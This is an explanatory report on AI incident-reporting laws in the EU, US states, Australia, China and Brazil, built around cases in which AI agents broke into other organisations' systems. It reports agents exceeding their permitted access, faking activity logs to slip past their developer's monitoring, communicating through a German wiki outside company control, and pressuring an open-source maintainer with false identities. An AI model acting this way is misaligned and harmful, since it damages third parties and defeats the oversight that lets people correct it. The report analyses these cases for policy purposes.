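OpenAI warned Hugging Face far more quickly than it warned Services Australia, about a week after the break-in and on the same day its responders connected the intrusion to its agents. But Hugging Face had already found and announced the intrusion, and would probably have worked out whose agents were responsible. OpenAI also had a team working on a live incident, whereas the Medicare case surfaced in a review of old runs. Services Australia needed the notice more than Hugging Face did because it suspected nothing, but for the same reason, a late notice had little immediate consequence for OpenAI.

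Anthropic's record suggests that taking a month to notify victims is not normal, even when they are unaware of the breach. Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations its own agents had broken into during tests. One had not replied when Anthropic published its findings, so even a prompt notice may not reach anyone. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

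In the Gemini case, Google's model got into three companies' systems in May, during a test that a contractor, Irregular, was running. Irregular did not tell Google until late July, so for about two months Google could not have warned the companies. Only Irregular could have shortened that part of the delay.

Each company in such an arrangement may also assume that the other will write to the victims, so a testing contract should specify who sends the notice and how soon. It would probably be better for Irregular to send the first message, since it holds the logs, and for Google to follow up on what the model did and whether other tests had the same problem. Irregular also built the tests in which Anthropic's models reached real companies, so one contractor may need to alert several developers as well as the victims.

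### Australia's review and what the government has adopted

On 24 September the government ordered a rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department's *Terms of Reference* cover reporting requirements, how agencies share information, the obligations of AI firms, the adequacy of existing law and the security of government networks. Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate collaborated on the review, although it also covered their own response. The government has published the recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

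On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Accepting a recommendation does not always mean adopting the measure. Several of the recommendations are only to consider something, as the wording in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) makes clear for the criminal law. In early December the position was roughly this:

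| Measure | Position |
| --- | --- |
| Closing the portal and moving its data | Done |
| Clearer rules for agencies on reporting and escalating incidents | Accepted, and the government says it has begun work on all 18 recommendations |
| An AI safety regulator that can impose large penalties | Announced, but not yet law |
| Security standards, independent testing and published safety plans | Announced as part of the planned AI law |
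| A duty on AI companies to report incidents | Announced, with no time limit yet |
| Criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" | To be considered |
| A "failure to prevent" offence | To be considered |

Reports differ on whether Australia has committed to mandatory reporting. Stanciuc writes that Australia will force AI companies to report hacks and other serious incidents, while UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises an article in The Guardian, says the government will consider mandatory reporting within set time limits. The most likely explanation is that the review recommended considering a duty and Albanese then promised one. Parliament has not yet voted on it, and the government expects to introduce the AI legislation in 2027. Until then, disclosure remains voluntary. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí,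 reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to the inquiry and said they would welcome a mandatory scheme.

The effect of a deadline will depend on when the clock starts. If it starts when a company learns of an incident, a three-day limit would have cut about 27 of the 98 days in the Medicare case, and none of the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. If it starts at the break-in, the limit would push companies to monitor their agents, but it would also penalise them for incidents they could not reasonably have found. According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. Without it, a company that found an old break-in nobody else had noticed would have a reason to keep quiet.

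The announcement also concerns notice to the government. In the Medicare case the government was the victim, so one message could both report the incident and warn the affected organisation. If an agent had damaged a private hotel in Sydney, a report to the government would help the hotel only if an official passed it on. Australia could address this by requiring companies to warn the affected organisation as well.

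The possible "failure to prevent" offence would apply where a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor in the Medicare case would probably have asked why an agent without the usual safeguards could reach live government websites, and the month of silence would have mattered much less.

Ministers had said in September that their taskforce would examine whether the breach was a crime. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police later told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation or prosecution because nobody had formally reported a crime. Services Australia, as the victim, could have made that report.

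## Legal duties to report, and their deadlines

In Australia, an AI company that discovers a break-in by one of its agents can still choose whether to tell the government. The EU and California already require reports of some AI incidents, and New York and Illinois will from the start of 2027. Older privacy and cybersecurity laws also apply, because they cover damage done with any kind of software. A company whose agent works across borders may therefore have to report one event to several authorities, with different deadlines.

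### The deadlines side by side

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, put most of their duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services such as energy, transport and cloud computing. DORA is the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. Percentages in the table refer to worldwide annual turnover unless otherwise stated.

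| Law | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Clock starts | Time limit | Highest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Provider of a high-risk system; the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by each country; €15 million or 3% where the AI Office enforces |
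| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Provider of one of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident; the Code names serious cybersecurity breaches | Provider becomes aware that its model was involved | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority if danger is imminent | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
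| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Frontier developers | State authorities | Essentially California's definition | Discovery | 72 hours | New York: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| GDPR | Controller | Data protection authority | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Controller becomes aware | 72 hours | €10 million or 2% |
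| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | National response team or cybersecurity authority | Incident with a significant effect on their services | Organisation becomes aware | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a month for a final report | €10 million or 2%; lower for less critical organisations |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Financial supervisor | Major IT incident | Firm classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware | Set by each country |
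| China, incident reporting measures of 2025 | Operators of networks in China | Provincial cyberspace office; police and sector regulator for critical infrastructure | "Relatively major" incident or worse | Discovery | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Set by the Cybersecurity Law and related laws |
| Brazil, LGPD | Controller | Data protection agency (ANPD) and the people affected | Incident that may cause significant risk or harm | Controller learns that it affected personal data | 3 working days | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation |

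None of these clocks starts until a company has discovered the incident.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 73 covers *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI safety components in certain regulated products and AI for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that check products on sale) in the EU countries where it occurred. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

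The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days are outer limits. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A provider could easily break this rule by accident with an agent, because the obvious repair is to rewrite the agent's instructions. It should save the old instructions, model version and tool list before making any such change.

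A deployer usually notices the harm before the provider does, and must tell the provider. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, under the Commission's draft guidance, a deployer who gets no answer within 24 hours takes on the provider's reporting duties. A hospital in Lisbon could therefore become responsible for the report if its provider in Seoul left an email unanswered over a weekend.

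The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but there are no high-risk systems for it to cover until the definition of those systems takes effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the chapter that contains the definition but not Article 73, which is in another chapter. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, therefore date the duty from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

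Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except for systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. A recruitment agent that a company released in November 2027 and never redesigned would not be subject to Article 73. Few agents remain unchanged for long, but companies will have a reason to describe their changes as minor. The Commission's guidance on reporting was due by 2 August 2025, and the Latvian central bank still lists it as a draft.

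The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Where one company makes both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, the Commission's AI regulator, the AI Office, generally supervises the system in place of national authorities. If such a system is high-risk, reports on it go to the AI Office, which must then inform the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Dublin and the harm happens in Lisbon, the new paragraph requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Portuguese one.

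### The most capable general-purpose models

The AI Act's other reporting duty already applies. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days.

The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to help demonstrate compliance. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces its text. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental-rights law or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day category matters most for agents that break into other people's systems,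 because it expressly includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights (trained parameters) out of the company.

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. This is fair to developers, who may know about a break-in for weeks before learning of their model's involvement, but it means a report can meet the deadline even if it comes weeks after the developer learned of the break-in. Warnings from downstream firms are therefore important, because they can alert the signatory to its model's involvement. Signatories promise to make it easier for downstream companies, users and other third parties to report incidents to them or to the AI Office.

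The first report must describe the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. It does not have to explain the root cause. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks, and within 60 days of resolving the incident they send a final report that includes the root cause. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's template lacks a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This seems minor, but it could make it harder for an authority to track many incidents at once.

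A company that has not signed the Code still has a legal duty to report, but its only deadline is "without undue delay". The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. In some of them, it asked how companies monitor their models after release.

### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

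No US federal law clearly requires companies to report an agent's escape or break-in, according to Fischer and Presta's article *AI Goes Off Script* (Center for European Policy Analysis, 2026). Sector-specific federal rules may still apply to the victim. A listed company, for example, must tell investors about a material cyber incident, whether a person or an agent caused it.

California's SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, they must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to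 Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or bodily injury caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the California State Assembly summarises as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased.

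Affected parties will probably not learn much from these reports, which the bill exempts from California's public records law (Sidley's copy of the bill, *Cal SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers*). From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), but Fisher Phillips describes these annual reports as anonymised. The law also requires the Office to accept reports from members of the public.

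New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. They say no break-in by an agent has clearly met that definition so far, so the shorter deadline may not apply to such break-ins.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Fischer and Presta describe the accord as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027.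 An outside auditor might discover incidents that a company had missed or kept to itself, but that would not in itself inform a government, and neither account mentions a deadline for doing so.

### Korea and the rest of the world

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose systems exceed a threshold of training computation to assess risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. This comes close to a reporting duty, but the submissions show how a company prepares for incidents, and the Act sets no deadline for reporting a particular one.

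*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that as of May 2026 only the EU and California had mandatory AI-specific incident reporting, with New York to follow in 2027. Illinois has since joined them. For most of the world's agents, any duty to report must come from a law that does not mention AI.

### General laws that apply to agents

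The GDPR requires a controller to report a breach of security, whatever the cause, if it leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The controller must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

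NIS2 also has a 72-hour deadline, preceded by an early warning within 24 hours. It protects the continuity of services, so an organisation must report incidents that significantly affect the services it provides. A deployer would usually have to report if an agent took down the deployer's own cloud platform, but probably not if the agent damaged only someone else's system. In that case, the victim might have to report if it is in a listed sector.

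DORA sets similar rules for financial firms, with shorter deadlines. If the booking agent had damaged a Dutch bank's systems, the bank would have to notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. DORA replaces NIS2's reporting rules for financial firms, so the bank would not report under both, but the GDPR would still apply to any customer data.

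China's deadlines are the shortest in the table. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had four hours to report a "relatively major" incident, such as a leak of personal data on more than a million people, and one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure. If the agent had exposed two million guest records from a Shanghai hotel chain, the chain would probably have had to report the leak before anyone in Amsterdam identified the agent as the cause, and its first report might well have blamed an unknown hacker.

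In Brazil, controllers must notify both the data protection agency and the affected people within three working days, and small organisations get twice as long. The GDPR sets a limit in hours only for the report to the authority.

### Every report due after the booking agent's mistake

The receptionist's call reached the travel firm at 01:00 on a Thursday in Amsterdam. Suppose that by 03:00, when it is still Wednesday in Rio, the firm's engineers have read the trace, found the open file of guest records and told the hotel group. Both companies now know that personal data is exposed, and the firm tells the Californian developer straight away. Under the laws in force in December 2026, the deadlines would be:

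| Latest time | Who reports | To whom | Law | Does the duty apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friday 03:00, Amsterdam | Travel firm | Dutch cybersecurity authorities | NIS2 early warning | Probably not, because its own service kept running |
| Sunday 03:00, Amsterdam | Travel firm | Dutch data protection authority | GDPR | Arguably |
| Sunday 03:00, Amsterdam | Hotel group | Authority in each EU country where affected guests live | GDPR | If it sells rooms to people in the EU |
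| End of Monday, Brasília | Hotel group | ANPD and the guests | LGPD | Yes, if the guests face significant risk or harm |
| Tuesday | Developer | AI Office | Article 55 and the Code | Only if this is a serious cybersecurity breach and the developer has signed |

The hotel group's report in Brazil is the clearest duty. The group is the controller of its guests' data, and both an overwritten reservations table and a public file of guest records are security incidents. The Brazilian deadline is three working days, which here are Thursday, Friday and Monday. Because of the weekend, it falls about two days later than the European deadline of 72 hours.

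The travel firm's position under the GDPR is less certain. It never meant to handle the guests' records and might argue that the hotel group is their only controller. But its agent opened the records, the agent's actions left the file on the internet, and copies are now in the firm's trace in Dublin. The GDPR covers processing in the context of an EU company's activities even when the people concerned live elsewhere. I expect a cautious firm to report by Sunday and correct the details later, since the law allows it to supply information in stages.

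The hotel group would also have to file more European reports than the travel firm whose agent did the damage. The travel firm is established in the Netherlands, so it would file one report, to the Dutch authority, which takes the lead for the whole EU. The hotel group has no office in the EU, and the European Data Protection Board's guidelines say that such a company must notify the authority of every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in the EU. With guests from nine EU countries, the hotel group would have to file nine reports by Sunday, in addition to the Brazilian one, while its staff were still rebuilding the reservations table.

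The German customer does not have to file a report, and on these facts neither does the company that rents out the Irish servers, because its service worked throughout.

### Which AI laws do not apply, and why privacy law does

Article 73 does not apply to this incident, for three reasons. The high-risk rules are not yet in force. Hotel booking is not on the list of sensitive uses, which Latvijas Banka summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Finally, the provider must report to the authorities of the member states where the incident occurred, and this one occurred in Brazil. Even if a Dutch company's high-risk agent caused serious harm in Rio, there would therefore be no authority to report to under Article 73.

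California's law does not apply because nobody was hurt and the loss was far below $1 billion. The result would be the same under New York's and Illinois's laws in 2027. All three laws cover only frontier developers, so the Dutch firm that chose the agent's tools and instructions would have no duty under them even after a disaster. Among the AI laws, only Article 55 arguably requires the developer to report, and that depends on whether damage to one hotel database is serious enough.

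Privacy law can apply where the AI laws do not because its reporting duties have a different trigger. Duties under the AI laws depend on the type of model or system involved and the severity of the harm, and most incidents fail one of these tests. Under the GDPR and the LGPD, the first test is whether an incident affected personal data. These duties fall on companies of any size, and nearly every business system contains personal data, so an agent that gets into someone else's database will usually find some.

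If the agent had instead overwritten the hotel group's price list and opened no guest records, the group might have sold rooms at a tenth of their price for a day and lost a lot of money. Neither privacy law would have required a report, and the AI laws would not have applied.

Privacy reporting rules also do not require the facts needed to stop other agents from doing the same thing. Article 33 of the GDPR requires a firm to report the nature of the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the remedy. A firm can do this without naming the model, its version or the instruction that led the agent to use a stranger's password. The Dutch authority would learn that guest records had leaked, but other travel firms using the same model release would get no warning.

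### One report or several

The main objection to parallel reporting duties is that they all fall due when a company is busiest. *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, from the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes a compliance headache that adds to the stress of the first hours and days after an incident. The staff who can explain what the agent did also have to stop it. Authorities use different forms, and a hurried company may give two authorities different figures for the same leak.

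Article 73 of the EU AI Act already limits duplicate reporting. If a provider of an AI system for sensitive uses has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives critical infrastructure under NIS2 as an example. However, an AI failure that disrupts a power grid would then be reported to the cybersecurity authority as an ordinary outage, and the AI regulator might learn of it only second-hand.

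The argument for separate reports is that each authority uses them differently. A cybersecurity team needs the attacking addresses within hours so that it can warn others. A privacy authority needs to know whose data leaked, and the AI Office needs the model's outputs and the chain of events, which may take weeks to establish. A company may also be more open with a team that helps it recover than with a regulator that can fine it. The Commission says that an AI Act report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends piloting *safe harbours*, which protect companies from some penalties when they report early and candidly.

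Separate reports help only if somebody compares them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the AI Act's two kinds of report go to different parts of the EU system, with no mandate to consolidate them or share them publicly. If a developer reports a model fault to the AI Office while twelve deployers report its effects to twelve national authorities, no one is obliged to put the thirteen reports together. A single form that software sends to every authority concerned would reduce the work and make the reports easier to compare. Each authority could still ask its own questions afterwards.

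The EU has proposed something close to this but has not adopted it. The proposal is part of a second Digital Omnibus, on data and cybersecurity, separate from the one on AI that became law in July. The Commission's original version would create a single EU entry point for reports, on the principle "report once, share many" (European Parliament, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would have a central role, and companies would use common templates (Bird & Bird, *Digital Omnibus package*). The proposal would cover laws including the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA but not the AI Act, according to Taylor Wessing. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asks lawmakers to add the AI Act.

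On 21 October, the member states agreed on a different version, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that this version would replace the EU entry point with a national one in each member state, plus an EU-level information point. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until the Parliament agrees on its own position. The existing deadlines stand until the Council and the Parliament reach a deal.

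The Council's version would also change the GDPR's reporting duty. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that controllers would have 96 hours instead of 72 and would have to report only breaches likely to result in a high risk to people. In the example, the travel firm's deadline would move from 03:00 on Sunday to 03:00 on Monday. The higher threshold matters more than the extra day. If the exposed file held passport numbers, the firm would probably still have to report the breach, but if it held only names and travel dates, the firm could reasonably decide that the risk was not high and report nothing. The change would weaken the law that currently produces most reports about agents, but it would spare companies many trivial reports.

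National entry points would help a Dutch firm that owes several reports in the Netherlands, but they would help the hotel group only if a report filed in one country counted in all the others. The Council's version includes provisions on cross-border notification, which lawmakers could use to give a foreign victim a single place to report. The hotel group would still have to report separately to the Brazilian agency.

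## Incidents that no reporting law clearly covers

A single entry point would make reports easier to file, but a company would still have to file one only where a law required it. Lawyers and officials disagree about whether any AI law required OpenAI to report that its agents broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. Other 2026 incidents fit the legal definitions even less well because nobody has shown that they caused measurable harm.

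### Hugging Face under EU and Californian law

| Element | EU: Article 55 and the Code of Practice | California: SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of harm | The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Nobody died or was hurt, so only the category for deceptive models could fit |
| Severity | "Serious", with no figure | The deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Cause | Direct or indirect | The model deceived its own developer to get around controls |
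| Model under internal test | Disputed | Excluded if the test was meant to provoke the deception |
| Official view | Covered once the model escapes and affects the EU market | Below the threshold |

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm, none of which describes credential theft very well. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports that the intruder took control of a Hugging Face server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The incident fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches much better, and OpenAI has signed the Code. A developer that had not signed could argue that a voluntary code cannot add a fifth kind of harm to the Act.

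The agents clearly caused the damage themselves, but it is disputed whether the Act's reporting rules cover an incident that happened during a test. The Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and Article 55 applies to models that a provider has placed on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the German think tank cep, concludes from these provisions that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release, and he points out that independent accident investigators in aviation cover test flights as well as certified ones.

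By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI's break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* also thinks the Act covers it. The official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

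The official's reading deals fairly well with the testing exemption, which does not cover tests in real-world conditions. An agent that attacks a live company is operating in the real world, whatever its developer intended. But the reading does not bring the incident under Article 55, because a model's escape does not place it on the EU market. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and if OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market, the company would have had to report that model's part in the break-in. An incident caused only by unreleased models would not have to be reported on that basis. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether to amend the Act.

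Privacy law is simpler here. HSF Kramer notes that a personal data breach is still a breach even if no human attacker was involved, so Hugging Face had to consider its own duties under privacy law regardless of what the AI Act required of OpenAI.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the break-in with each part of California's definition. Three of the four categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer, has three conditions.

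The first condition is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evaluation organisation METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local (2026). This looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

The second condition is that the deception happened outside a test meant to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as excluding OpenAI's kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a sealed environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so the exclusion may not apply. Their reading seems closer to the wording of the law.

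The third condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The break-in injured nobody and cost little money, and Arnold and Llerena think it is far from the mass casualties the law is aimed at. The law requires a demonstrated increase in risk, though one could argue that a state should want to hear about a warning sign like hundreds of agents cooperating to escape.

California officials say OpenAI did not have to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR published its findings about the logs, so the state might now judge the deception differently, though the condition about catastrophic risk would still apply. The law is narrow partly by design, as lawmakers cut some categories back to incidents that actually result in harm, according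 to a California State Assembly analysis.

The state has one other way to learn of such events. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A break-in might appear in a summary, but only if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk.

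In August, OpenAI proposed widening SB 53 to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That would include the Hugging Face incident and, because of the word "could", perhaps some failed attempts. It would not include an agent that overwrote a hotel's price list without reading anything confidential. New York and Illinois use California's definition, so the result for OpenAI would probably be the same there in 2027.

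### What the EU's AI Office did

In late July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office then decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both of them formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report of 14 October.

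ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, later described two rounds of questions. In the first, sent in August, the AI Office also asked how the largest developers use outside experts to test their models. The companies answered, and the office was still analysing their answers in November. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had taken place in Europe.

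Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, because the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing and because the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A wider duty to report would not fix the first problem, since a developer cannot report what it has not noticed.

The requests are legally binding. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that if the answers fall short, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to correct faults and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to report an incident. Virkkunen called the requests a first step and said only that investigations were possible,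 although several news sites describe the requests as an investigation. The Commission has not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

The dispute about unreleased models could return at this stage, because the AI Office uses these requests to check compliance with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A developer could reply that the rules never applied to a model it had not released, but it would face a fine if a court disagreed.

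### Near misses, small harms and agents that interact

In July the UK's AI Security Institute was testing advanced agents on a cybersecurity challenge when some of them acted against real projects and people. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figures do not show how often commercial products misbehave.

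Under a definition based on harm, whether this was a reportable incident depended on the maintainer's refusal, though the agent would have behaved the same way up to that point if the maintainer had said yes. The AI Act also requires the provider to report. Here a government institute was running the agent, so the provider would have depended on the institute to tell it what happened.

Harm can also build up from events that are each too small to report. Suppose the booking agent double-books one room at each of 2,000 hotels, and each hotel loses 150 euros. The total loss is 300,000 euros, but no hotel has suffered serious harm. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems for assuming a single occurrence. They cite an attack that Anthropic reported in November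 2025, in which state-linked hackers divided their work into tasks that each looked innocent to Claude. It is also hard to say when the reporting deadline should start, since no single complaint shows the firm that something serious has happened.

Fernández Ashman et al. also object that the guidelines assume a single system is at fault. When pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to each other, prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to each other and erased nearly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes. Similarly, ten travel firms' agents might each hold a few hotel rooms while comparing prices. The hotel's pricing agent might treat the holds as demand and double its rates, even though every agent was working as its maker intended.

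The words "directly or indirectly" in the Act may narrow this gap. Latham & Watkins report that an indirect link is enough under the Commission's draft, such as when a wrong medical analysis harms a patient only after a doctor acts on it. An authority could therefore treat each travel agent as a contributing cause. But each firm would see only its own agent's ordinary behaviour and have no reason to think it had to report anything.

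### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents, apparently working on the company's own tasks, left roughly 18,000 posts on the dormant German wiki over about two months in the spring of 2026. OpenAI knew about the episode but did not disclose it because, The Business Times reports, it did not consider the episode a security incident.

OpenAI's explanation is defensible under most security definitions. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable damage, and writing on a wiki may not require a break-in. SB 53 did not cover the episode either, according to Mission Local. But the agents had found a way to communicate outside the company's control. If OpenAI had noticed and reported this in May, regulators would have had a warning before agents that cooperated in a similar way broke into Hugging Face.

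The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI eventually filed an incident report with the Commission. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when. He also did not say which duty it met, and the wiki episode does not clearly fit any of the Code's categories. Outside researchers, not the AI Office, revealed the episode.

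### The American definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance with a definition of an incident that does not require harm. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), an "SI control incident" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence") happens when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those safeguards can be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to limit the task or keep humans in charge.

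"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If the booking agent used the hotel's maintenance login on its own initiative, that was a control incident. If an attacker directed it to with hidden text on a web page, the guidance would treat the action as instructed, although the hotel's loss would be the same. The distinction helps engineers because they would fix the two faults differently, but a company could also use it to leave the second case out of its count of control incidents.

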